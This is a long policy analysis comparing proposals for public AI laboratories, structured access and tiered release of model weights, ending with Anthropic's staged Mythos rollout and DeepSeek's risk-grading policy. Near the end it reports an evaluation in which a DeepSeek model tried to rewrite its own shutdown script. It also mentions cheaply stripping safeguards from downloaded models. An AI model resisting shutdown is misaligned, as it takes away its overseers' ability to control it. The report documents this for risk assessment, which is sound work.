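LAION proposed to separate the two groups of models by "broad scientific consensus", but it did not say who would declare that a consensus existed, and it named no committee, vote or test. In the spring of 2023, prominent researchers publicly disagreed about whether anyone should train a model stronger than GPT-4. In the open letter, LAION itself objected to the legal term "general purpose AI" partly because the term lacked broad scientific consensus. If scientists can't agree on what to call a class of models, they may take a long time to agree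 that one of them is too dangerous to publish.

LAION also did not say whether the laboratory should publish a model before scientists reach a consensus on its safety, a choice that largely determines whether the laboratory is open or restricts access. Suppose it finishes a model in January. In February some researchers suspect that the model could help someone design a pathogen, others disagree, and the field accepts the danger only in September. If the laboratory publishes unless there is a consensus against it, the weights will have been public for months by September, and the sandbox can no longer contain them. If it withholds the model until there is a consensus that it is safe, a determined minority of scientists can keep it closed indefinitely, and the laboratory would in practice restrict access.

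Strict openness makes it even harder to withhold a model. In its letter, LAION included the weights, the data, the training code and the code for running a model in an open-source release. If the laboratory had published all of this for one model and then withheld a larger successor built in much the same way, any group with enough chips could train something similar. The laboratory would also have to withhold the method, and perhaps some of the safety findings, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon can help someone build one.

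This mattered less in 2023. NTIA found in 2024 that no available model gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, which suggests that the exception might have covered very few models, if any. By the autumn of 2026, a downloadable model could build complete cyberattack tools, so a laboratory working near the frontier today would probably have to consider the exception for every major release.

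LAION's supporters could fix much of this in the laboratory's charter. Before training began, the laboratory could write down which abilities it would test for and what result would stop publication. The charter could name the people who decide and set a waiting period, after which the laboratory would publish the model unless they objected. Someone would still have to choose those people, and they would sometimes be wrong, but everyone would know the default in advance. Other campaigns still have to settle the same questions. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, for example, gives priority to open-source development "when it does not endanger the public".

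### Weights without machines

LAION mostly argued for public computers as a way to train models. Other researchers have since argued that the public also needs help using them.

In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) defined public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public chatbot service, a national agency, or something like a library that helps people use a range of models. They presented it as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative, because officials who have built and run AI systems will know more about what they are regulating. They also warned that a public model risks becoming irrelevant if it can't compete with private ones.

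Their version of public AI does not require publishing the model. They described it as an alternative to both open-source and corporate AI, and considered a public body that publishes statistics about a model but not all its weights. They accepted that transparency can conflict with safety. To prevent misuse, they emphasized governing how a model is made more than monitoring its users, partly because models on private devices are hard to monitor.

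Two of the same researchers later brought open source into the plan. Tan, Vincent and colleagues, including LAION's Jitsev, first posted *Position* (2026) in July 2025. They argue that published weights alone are "inert". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. A published file of weights fits this definition, but the chips that run it don't, because a chip busy with one person's question is unavailable for another's. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library of free books so vast that visitors have to hire a private guide to find anything.

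Users lack more than chips. A company that runs its own model learns from millions of conversations in which the model fails, while records of an open model's use are scattered among the many firms that host it. The software also needs maintenance. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, and finds that the early investment in the company behind it could not pay for full-time maintenance indefinitely. The paper recommends public funding for such tools. Tan and colleagues add that open models are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot reliably keep up the necessary testing and monitoring.

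The obvious objection is that the market already provides the machines to run open-weight models. Muse Glimmer runs on a good laptop, and seven companies were hosting Kimi K3 on the day it came out. Tan and colleagues answer that this confuses what is available now with what will last. They note that Alibaba ended free access to its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and cite a report that Meta was turning towards closed models. Neither example is decisive, because other hosts can go on selling an open-weight model after one withdraws it, and Meta published Muse Glimmer's weights in August. But Meta could have withheld them, and no host can offer the next model if its developer keeps the weights. The concern that access won't last is therefore a better argument for public training than for public hosting.

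Tan and colleagues compare monthly downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026 to show that public training can work. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million, against 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for OLMo 3 7B, two models from non-profit groups. LAION's CLAP, which matches sounds with text, had 14 million. LAION had used public supercomputers, and Tan and colleagues take its success as evidence that publicly supported groups can keep up with private ones. This is good evidence for specialised models, which other developers build into their own products, but little evidence for general models at the frontier, which need far more computing.

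Public hosting is most useful for models that commercial hosts have little reason to offer. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility gives people free use of such models on donated computers. According to Public AI, version 1.5 of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, went live there in July 2026. The partners that supply models and computing include public centres in Jülich and Australia, but also Amazon Web Services and Intel. This gives some support to *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024), which argues that the public sector cannot do without private partners and that AI specialists who work cheaply out of a sense of mission do not exist. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, which would reduce the reliance on donors.

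The point about inert weights supports a public laboratory more than it supports publishing the models. If most people can only use a large model on somebody else's machines, a laboratory that hosts the model and keeps the weights can give them most of what they would get from publication. They would lose the ability to run the model on confidential records on their own machines, to alter it without permission, and to keep it if a later government closes the service. Those losses would matter to a hospital or a university, but less to somebody who wants help with a letter.

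Supporters of publication also appeal to fairness. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) puts the argument as "public money, public AI": if taxpayers fund AI research, the researchers should release the models, code and data under permissive licences. This is a sensible default, and it addresses the worry that private firms will capture the benefit of public spending. But it can't settle whether to release dangerous models, since taxpayers also fund research that governments keep secret for good reason.

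### An Airbus for AI

In *Airbus for AI* (2025), Tan, Jackson and colleagues share LAION's aim of pooling public resources but doubt that a research laboratory is the right means. They argue that publicly funded models mostly go unused because the institutions behind them lack product skills and access to risk capital. They expect a consortium modelled on CERN to have the same weakness, and say that a competitor to OpenAI needs one product strategy instead of twenty research agendas.

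One proposal for a public laboratory is based on Airbus, the aircraft maker that France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, created because no single European firm could match Boeing. Countries such as Canada, Japan, Germany and South Korea would each nominate a company or laboratory. These would form a Public AI Company to train large general models, share chips and staff, and sell access through a single interface. Each national member would then adapt the models to its own language and laws and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

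They want to start with a team of ten, who would spend three months building a first product on existing open models, using 100,000 hours of GPU time at a cost of about $150,000. LAION's 100,000 accelerators would use that much GPU time in an hour. In an interview published by Reed, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimated that frontier models for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years. In *The Moonshot*, he dismisses lesser efforts as "sovereignty theatre". This first project would test whether the partners can work together and whether anyone wants the product, but it would reveal little about whether they could train a frontier model.

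The company would also have to earn money, which makes publication harder. Tan, Jackson and colleagues call open source "a mode of production, not a business model". They suggest that national members might operate as public utilities, like electricity networks. A regulator typically lets such a utility charge:

allowed revenue = running costs + yearly depreciation + permitted rate of return × value of assets

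Suppose a member spends $900 million on training computers, recovers the cost over three years and is allowed to earn a 6 percent return. In the first year it could charge $300 million for depreciation and $54 million in returns, on top of running costs. (The figures are invented, though the brief suggests recovery over two or three years.) An electricity network can collect such charges because its customers cannot switch to another network. If the company publishes its weights, competing hosts would undercut its charges, which is the problem Hedlin wanted public money to solve. Governments would then have to pay for training with taxes or keep some part of the product private.

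The brief leaves this choice open. It suggests regulators could tie new investment to "open-weights releases or independent audits", so a member could satisfy the condition without publishing anything. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025), which Tan co-wrote, goes further, proposing that the joint laboratory train open-source base models and make them freely available. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. The national companies could publish the base model and sell their own finished versions, a division LAION also recommended to Parliament in September 2023.

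That would give the companies something to sell, but it would not help with misuse. A base model has not had most of the training that makes models refuse harmful requests, so people who downloaded it would have few safeguards to remove.

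## The case for a public laboratory that restricts access

If a laboratory keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot alter them to remove the safeguards. The laboratory can still let people use the model on its own machines, and it can tighten the terms of access if the model proves more dangerous than expected. A company can do all this too, but those who want governments to do it argue that companies racing for customers cut corners on safety, and that voters have no say in what the companies decide.

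The proposals differ mainly in how much they would restrict. At the mild end, a European laboratory would publish most of its work and withhold only its riskiest models. At the strict end, an international facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train the most advanced models.

### A European "CERN for AI"

The most detailed plan comes from a European think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, set out in 2024 what such a laboratory would need and what it would cost. In early 2025, largely the same group added rules on access, membership and government control in *Building CERN for AI*. They were responding to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who had promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does.

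The laboratory's main task would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, which Juijn and colleagues consider an unsolved scientific problem. The American companies have more chips and years of confidential know-how, so instead of copying them, the laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on approaches they neglect, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. It would still train large models, as parts of these systems and to earn money.

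The researchers would work in one hub, in a city that could attract foreign staff. The chips would sit in one to five computing sites with plenty of space and clean power. Juijn and colleagues limited the number of sites because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and spreading them across every member country would slow training too much. They wanted 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which they thought would make the laboratory competitive with leading companies by 2026. Under the EU's existing AI Factories programme, a single site could buy about 5,000.

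Their budget for 2025 to 2028 comes to €31.5 billion, which they round to a range of €30–35 billion:

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
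| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion, but this hardly affects the total. A more serious problem is that the money covers only three years. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so members would soon have to pay for replacements. Even a research programme begun on the first day would outlast the initial budget, because the Centre wants programmes to run for five to seven years.

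Most of the money would come from the EU and the member countries, with some from companies. Juijn and colleagues propose screening the companies rigorously, because some might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. Companies could advise the laboratory but not control it, and those that paid for a particular programme could receive part of the rights to its results. The laboratory would also earn money by licensing models and renting out spare chips. It could share this income through a shareholder system designed to favour smaller countries, or reinvest it in research.

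The EU could set up the laboratory's legal structure quickly. Lawyers commissioned by the think tank recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take both public and private money. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, has this form and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

### Publish, license or keep

At first, this laboratory would look much like LAION's. It would publish its models so that small firms could build on them, and would restrict access only as the models became more dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations describes three stages:

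- The laboratory publishes the model as open source.
- If publication would be too risky, the laboratory gives the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. The firms adapt the model and sell access to it.
- If the model raises extreme security concerns, the laboratory keeps the weights and sells access from its own machines.

The laboratory's leaders and an expert board would write the danger thresholds in advance, and a board of national representatives would approve them. For example, a model that reached a certain level of skill in synthetic biology might trigger extra monitoring and stronger protection against theft. This plan fills part of the gap that LAION left because it names the people who decide, but they would still have to choose the thresholds. The think tank refers them to the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

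Only the last of these stages is controlled access. Licensing has the same weakness as Meta's plan for LLaMA, but involves models that the laboratory has already judged too dangerous to publish. Each licensed firm is another place from which the weights could be stolen or accidentally leaked, and the risk grows each year the firms hold them. The laboratory could lower the risk by requiring strict security from every firm, but fewer firms would then qualify.

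The laboratory would also have a financial motive to call a model dangerous and license it rather than release it openly. It would earn little from a model that anyone could download, whereas the think tank expects that access to the most dangerous models could bring in more than the research costs. Since the plan favours licensing over running a service, the laboratory might also hand out copies that it ought to keep. The advisory boards might catch both mistakes, but the member countries that make the final decision would share the income.

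Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, considers the same two routes for a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he compares licensing to enriching uranium at a central plant and shipping it to power stations. Inspectors check that the stations do not divert the fuel, and an international agency would check that licensed firms did not copy the model or train it for dangerous purposes. Uranium is easier to guard because inspectors can measure how much is missing after a theft. Copying a model leaves the original file untouched, so inspectors would need to watch the machines continuously.

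Even if the laboratory gives out no copies of its models, someone may steal one. Juijn and colleagues would place most of the laboratory's work at level 1 or 2 of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, open to outside partners, and its sensitive work at level 3 or 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Only level 5 is meant to stop those hackers' top-priority operations.

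A frontier model would surely be such a priority, so the proposed levels would protect it much better against criminals than against a major power. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might eventually need level 5. At the highest security levels, according to Belfield, staff may have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones, reveal their finances and drug habits to investigators, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. He expects these conditions to hurt recruitment and slow research. The European laboratory would be especially vulnerable to these effects, because it depends on persuading scientists to leave well-paid jobs in industry.

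### Access as a reason to cooperate

A laboratory that decides who uses its models can set conditions for access. Under the European plan, full members would pay more and meet stricter standards on democracy and the rule of law. In return, they would get voting rights and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would have access only to less sensitive research and to products that run on the laboratory's machines.

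Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) apply the idea internationally in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The group included academics as well as staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One institution they describe, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would build advanced models or buy access to companies' models, and provide them to countries that the market serves badly. The Collaborative could also offer its technology to governments that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Its experts could study dangerous abilities before they appeared elsewhere, and use its models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

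One of the two main difficulties Ho and colleagues see is that poorer countries lack far more than access. They may also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can put a model to use, so money spent on the Collaborative might do less good than other aid. Ho and colleagues say the Collaborative could work with existing development programmes to help build these things, but they concede that this would be expensive and that they do not know whether it would compete well with the alternatives.

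The other difficulty is that sharing useful models may also spread dangerous knowledge. A model that can defend a power grid can probably also attack one, and a member could copy its weights or use its answers to train an imitation. The proposed safeguards are to restrict the movement of weights, make sure that members understand the risks, and exclude states likely to use the technology for war. These measures would reduce the danger largely by reducing access. They would also weaken the inducement, because the Collaborative may have to exclude the governments whose restraint matters most.

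The same paper describes an AI Safety Project, which might not train frontier models. It would gather leading researchers, give them large amounts of computing power and obtain access to models through agreements with the companies that made them, which would keep the weights. The project would publish its safety findings, and its members could jointly own or cheaply license any commercial inventions.

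Companies have good reasons to refuse, because visiting researchers might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues would limit membership and divide up sensitive information. They point out that researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities without having its weights, and that those who study its internal workings may not need the newest model. They also propose joint appointments to keep the project from taking safety experts away from the companies building the models. These answers make the project practical, but the companies could still end the agreements, a risk that a public laboratory with its own models would avoid.

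### With and without a ban

Under all these plans, other developers could keep training and publishing models. This limits what a restricted laboratory can achieve, because a criminal can use the best model anyone has published.

Suppose a company has published a model that scores 50 on a test of hacking ability, and the public laboratory has one that scores 60. If the laboratory publishes its model, everyone can use it. If it keeps the weights private, everyone can still use the company's model, just as they could if the laboratory did not exist. On this measure, a laboratory that restricts access is safer than one that publishes, but no safer than having no laboratory. Restricting access also stops mattering once another developer publishes a model that scores 60. The laboratory could still do valuable research, reduce Europe's dependence on foreign companies and give defenders a head start,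 but it would not stop others from releasing models without restriction.

If companies keep publishing models as good as the best closed ones, Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to spend less on training its own models and more on improving the published ones. If evidence emerged that the next generation could, for example, help people design biological weapons, they think governments should restrict open releases in general and the laboratory should develop closed models under its higher level of security. The general restriction would keep dangerous weights out of circulation. The laboratory would give researchers and businesses another way to use such models, which might make the restriction easier to accept.

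A government could also hold rivals back by controlling something they need. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests an international megaproject, another "CERN for AI", as an alternative to projects run by single companies or countries. Belfield, one of its co-authors, developed the idea into his proposed allied partnership. The US government would make the main decisions, and the computing sites would be in the United States. Allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would share the cost, supply chips and staff, and have a right to be consulted. They could protest or leave but would probably not have a vote.

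Belfield explicitly avoids a ban. If the partnership went well, chip makers would sell their newest products to it first, and perhaps only to it. Other developers would get those chips when the partnership moved to the next generation, which he expects every one to two years. They could still build smaller models, adapt the partnership's models or join it. This would slow rivals as long as the newest chips gave a decisive advantage, but it would not stop them from publishing what they made.

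The partnership would also restrain Chinese developers less than American and European ones. Belfield excludes China because of the risk of spying and relies on export controls to keep Chinese developers behind the frontier. Yet by 2026, with American controls on chip sales in place, Chinese companies were publishing most of the best open-weight models, which trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. If the partnership absorbed American and European developers, Chinese models could become the only strong ones available to download, an outcome that supporters of unrestricted release already fear.

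In the strictest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) call for a treaty that would create one secure facility and ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of computing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same institution as the world's only AGI project, alongside a global cap on computing power.

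Signatories would order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit. They would check one another's compliance, track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that had not signed. Researchers at the facility would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and make more capable ones only after proving those safe. Reviewers would vet all research before anyone shared it, even with member countries, because a method for making small models more capable could make large ones more dangerous. Members would share the benefits, which the authors expect to begin with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

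The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who may use the models | What it shares | Ban on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European "CERN for AI" | Everyone at first; later the laboratory and licensed firms, or the laboratory alone | Everyone, or customers of the firms or the laboratory | Models and research, unless too dangerous | No, but governments might restrict open releases |
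| Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative or the companies that supply it | Member and underserved countries | Technology it considers safe | No |
| AI Safety Project | The companies | The project's researchers | Safety findings | No |
| Allied partnership | The partnership, and perhaps licensed bodies in member countries | Users in member countries | Perhaps edited safety results, to reassure rival states | No, but it may get the newest chips first |
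| MAGIC | The consortium | Its own researchers, and later member countries if the models prove safe | Results that pass a safety review | Yes, above a computing limit |

### How far a ban would reach

A ban on training would stop new models from appearing, but copies of released models such as Kimi K3 would stay on people's disks, and their owners could keep changing them with little computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single GPU. A run that small would fall far below any practical limit on computing power. MAGIC could therefore replace unrestricted release only for models more capable than those already public, and the public models would become more capable the longer governments waited.

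In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations for training a model. The largest LLaMA model took about half that, so the limit would not have prevented Meta from training it or prevented its leak. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit, and that Llama 3, which Meta published in 2024, took 4 × 10^25.

Today the same limit would affect models that run on a laptop. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a developer could train a model the size of Muse Glimmer's text part on only about six trillion tokens before exceeding it. The paper says the ban would spare most current AI work because narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue. This claim was easier to defend when few general models came near the limit.

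The limit also could not stay where it was, because better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training a model of any given ability. That cost falls about tenfold every two years, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 cost $41 million to train. At that rate, an equally capable model would cost about $4 million two years later and $400,000 after four. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC should lower the limit over time. But each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the ban and give inspectors more places to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the narrower claim that such controls can keep working for the most capable models of the day, as long as greater scale still brings greater ability.

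The ban also needs nearly every important country to join. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but imagine that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans and then turn them into a treaty, perhaps with China as a joint sponsor. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". If China stayed out and its developers kept publishing, open release would continue alongside MAGIC, which would then be just another laboratory, with a much heavier burden on its members.

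The promise of shared benefits is meant to persuade countries to join. Most have little prospect of training a frontier model, so they would give up little and gain a share of the results. The countries with leading AI companies would give up the most.

### The risks of relying on one laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety research than a monopoly. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though every additional site would make the network harder to secure. They see a similar conflict between letting many countries take part and keeping secrets. They propose that as many countries as possible comply with the ban, but that only carefully selected people do the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust a facility whose most important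 work they could not see.

The authors support their confidence in secrecy with the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The American military hid the project's purpose from the public until the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the project's most important spy, and several Americans who also passed on secrets. The example shows that a government can hide a large project from its own citizens more easily than from a determined rival. A publicly overseen laboratory needs roughly the opposite, since it must keep secrets from rivals while remaining open to public scrutiny.

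Belfield's partnership raises a milder version of the same worry about power, since it would reduce perhaps four leading Western projects to one. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that a project answerable to several democracies would be harder to misuse than one run by a single company or government. He would also have Congress and the courts oversee it. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and the allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The argument from rising costs has weakened since he wrote, because several Chinese companies now train models close to the frontier, so governments that created a single project would be concentrating AI more by choice than by necessity.

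Another problem is that MAGIC's rule on proof would require its researchers to stop and wait for a breakthrough if they could not show that a model was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they hope to develop. Their examples include "cognitive emulation", an attempt by Miotti's company, Conjecture, to build predictable systems that imitate human reasoning. If none of these designs succeeded, the facility would have nothing more capable to offer its members, who would still have to enforce the ban as training runs became cheaper.

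## The case for leaving models with companies under state supervision

Under a treaty like MAGIC, governments would build one laboratory and stop everyone else from training the most capable models. Governments could instead leave the models with the companies that already have them. Each company would decide how much access to give, model by model and user by user, while public officials tested the models and set limits on those decisions. Supporters think this could provide most of what people want from open release while keeping the most dangerous weights private.

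### Lending the tool

Shevlane (2022) named the approach in *Structured Access*. He points out that model weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without seeing the weights. Developers who worry about misuse usually ask how much of the information to publish. Shevlane thinks no amount is right for a model with both good and bad uses, because a user who knows enough for the good uses also knows enough for the bad ones.

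Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot model prone to offensive replies, without the code that produces text. Users could not generate replies with the published files alone, but they could get the chatbot working with substitute code found online.

A developer that lends out the tool can allow some uses and refuse others. Laboratories that print DNA to order can work in much the same way, by screening each order before they fill it. Shevlane divides the controls that an AI developer needs into two groups:

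- Use controls limit what people do with the model. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but it can also vet customers, cap the number of queries, watch for abuse and change the rules later.
- Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping those limits by altering the model, rebuilding it or training an imitation on its answers.

Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers prevents most unauthorised alteration. For models that run on the user's machine, Shevlane lists several technical locks but calls this approach "an uphill struggle". One lock adds weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them, and another makes the model work badly without a secret key.

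Rules about customers can also catch misuse that a filter on the text would miss. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A cheerful message about a new phone looks the same whether a shop or a spammer asked for it. A company that knows its customer and sees 40,000 such messages go out is much more likely than a filter to tell the two apart.

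Structured access is broader than controlled access because it includes services open to any paying customer, as long as the developer enforces limits. But the developer has to run the servers, and Shevlane recognises that many university groups cannot afford to. He suggests a shared hub, a "GitHub for structured access", which would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which abilities.

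### Substitutes for open release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the benefit of open release such arrangements could preserve. They thought open release had done more good than harm until then, but that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They looked for other ways to achieve three benefits of open release: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI.

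One proposal for scrutinizing models is staged release. The developer offers a small version of the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, fixes problems and only then offers a larger version. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between versions, it also learns that publishing the weights would be unsafe, because users could remove those safeguards. Staged release takes longer, and the developer may lose customers to rivals that do not wait.

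Outsiders can also attack a model without having its weights. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. OpenAI later offered $20,000 in prizes to members of the public who reported safety failures in ChatGPT, and received more than 1,500 submissions. Few described anything that OpenAI's own testers had missed. The public may have found little because little was left to find, or because people who can only type questions cannot examine the model very deeply.

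Seger and colleagues suggest that companies support progress by letting outside developers connect a model to other services, after a review of each connection. Selected partners could download the weights if the company had checked their identity, past work and funding. The company could also put a unique fingerprint in each copy, which would help identify who leaked a model. This might make recipients more careful, but it would not recover the leaked copy.

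The third benefit, wider control, is the hardest to replace, partly because people mean several things by "democratising" AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish wider participation in development, use, profits and governance, and think open release helps development most and governance least. Some benefits can spread without wide access to the model. If a model can design both medicines and poisons, a few approved chemists can run it and everyone can have the medicines. For governance, Seger and colleagues recommend putting major decisions to representative groups of citizens, or giving democratically chosen boards a say inside the companies.

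Seger and colleagues accept that these substitutes do not make up for every loss. The substitutes mostly serve people who know what they want to do, apply for permission and qualify for it. They offer much less to a hobbyist with an odd idea and no credentials, or to a hospital that cannot send its records to anyone.

### Four degrees of openness

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, arranged similar options into tiers, in a paper that they finished in July 2025 and posted to a research archive the following February. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the European "CERN for AI", and their scheme resembles the stages they would apply in that laboratory. Here, though, private developers would do the sorting, using standards that public institutes helped to write. There are four degrees of access:

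- **Open weights.** Anyone may download the model. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain suitable for most systems, but want the developer to assess the risks first.
- **Verified downloads.** If a frontier model crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials receive the weights. They must follow security rules, as they do when they use medical data from UK Biobank.
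- **Sandboxes.** A wider group of researchers and developers experiments with the model in an isolated environment and never receives the weights.
- **No release.** If the developer cannot release the model safely, it does not release it.

The verified download is the weak point because it carries the same risk of a leak as Meta's plan for LLaMA. The comparison with UK Biobank is also less reassuring than it looks, since a leak of medical records mainly harms the people described in them, whereas a leaked model could help whoever obtains it to harm anyone. Giving the same researchers access through a sandbox would be safer, so the download makes sense only for work that they cannot do remotely.

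Özcan and colleagues would give much of the work of setting thresholds to state AI safety institutes, helped by specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. They like the British institute's "safety case", in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a model's safety, gives the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. This format makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but someone must still decide how much risk to accept.

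Two reports on biological weapons show how hard it can be to assign a model to a tier. The US National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that they could not independently produce a pandemic pathogen. The research organisation RAND focused on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise. An official who read only the Academies' report might leave a new language model in the open tier, while one who read only RAND's might move it to a sandbox.

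Better safeguards could let developers publish more capable models. Özcan and colleagues mention training methods that make safeguards harder to remove and "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest intact, but they describe both as early-stage. Besides hostile users, developers have to plan for users who weaken safeguards by accident. In research the paper cites, well-meaning users did this while adapting a model, and standard tests often did not detect it.

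### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has already widened access to one class of model in stages. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards around its hacking abilities.

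In Shevlane's terms, Anthropic began with a strict procedural control, a list of approved users, and later relied more on technical controls. The programme let some defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems before most attackers could use a comparable model. It also shows that a company can act quickly when it already has the model and the servers, because no government has to pass a budget or hire a laboratory director first.

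The Commerce Department's order in June showed the main weakness and main advantage of the approach. Fable's safeguards were imperfect, but because Anthropic held the weights, it could withdraw the model and later restore it.

Anthropic also chose the members of Project Glasswing, and a list of approved defenders helps only the people on it. The Hugging Face staff whom hosted models refused to help during the July attack were the kind of people such a list is meant to cover. A regional hospital or the two volunteers who maintain a widely used program are easier to overlook than a large software company, and attackers can exploit their software too.

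### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a harder problem because it normally publishes its weights. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company still favours open weights, but it now requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for letting people download it.

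DeepSeek grades each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. A model with a mediocre overall score can therefore still get the highest risk grade in biology. The grades depend on how the model compares with others:

| Grade in one risk area | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
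|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

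Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 75. A new DeepSeek model that scores 68 is L2. If another company publishes a model that scores 70 before DeepSeek makes its decision, the same model becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. (The scores are invented, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers.)

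DeepSeek's procedure applies the idea of marginal risk and has the weakness NTIA had warned about, which is that one careless release makes the next easier to justify. An L1 model must still pass a safety assessment, but DeepSeek requires the additional red-line analysis only for models at L2 and above.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's evaluators have to determine what each model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the planned form of release reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests with the online service's filters switched off.

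A provider's filters can make a large difference. About a week before DeepSeek posted the policy, Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them.

According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so. Assessing tendencies is less useful when the weights are published, because anyone who has them can change how the model tends to behave, as testers did cheaply with Zhipu's model. Testing a model with its filters off therefore shows how it behaves when an ordinary user downloads it, but not how it behaves after a hostile user has altered it. Seger and colleagues wanted every risk assessment to consider such changes.

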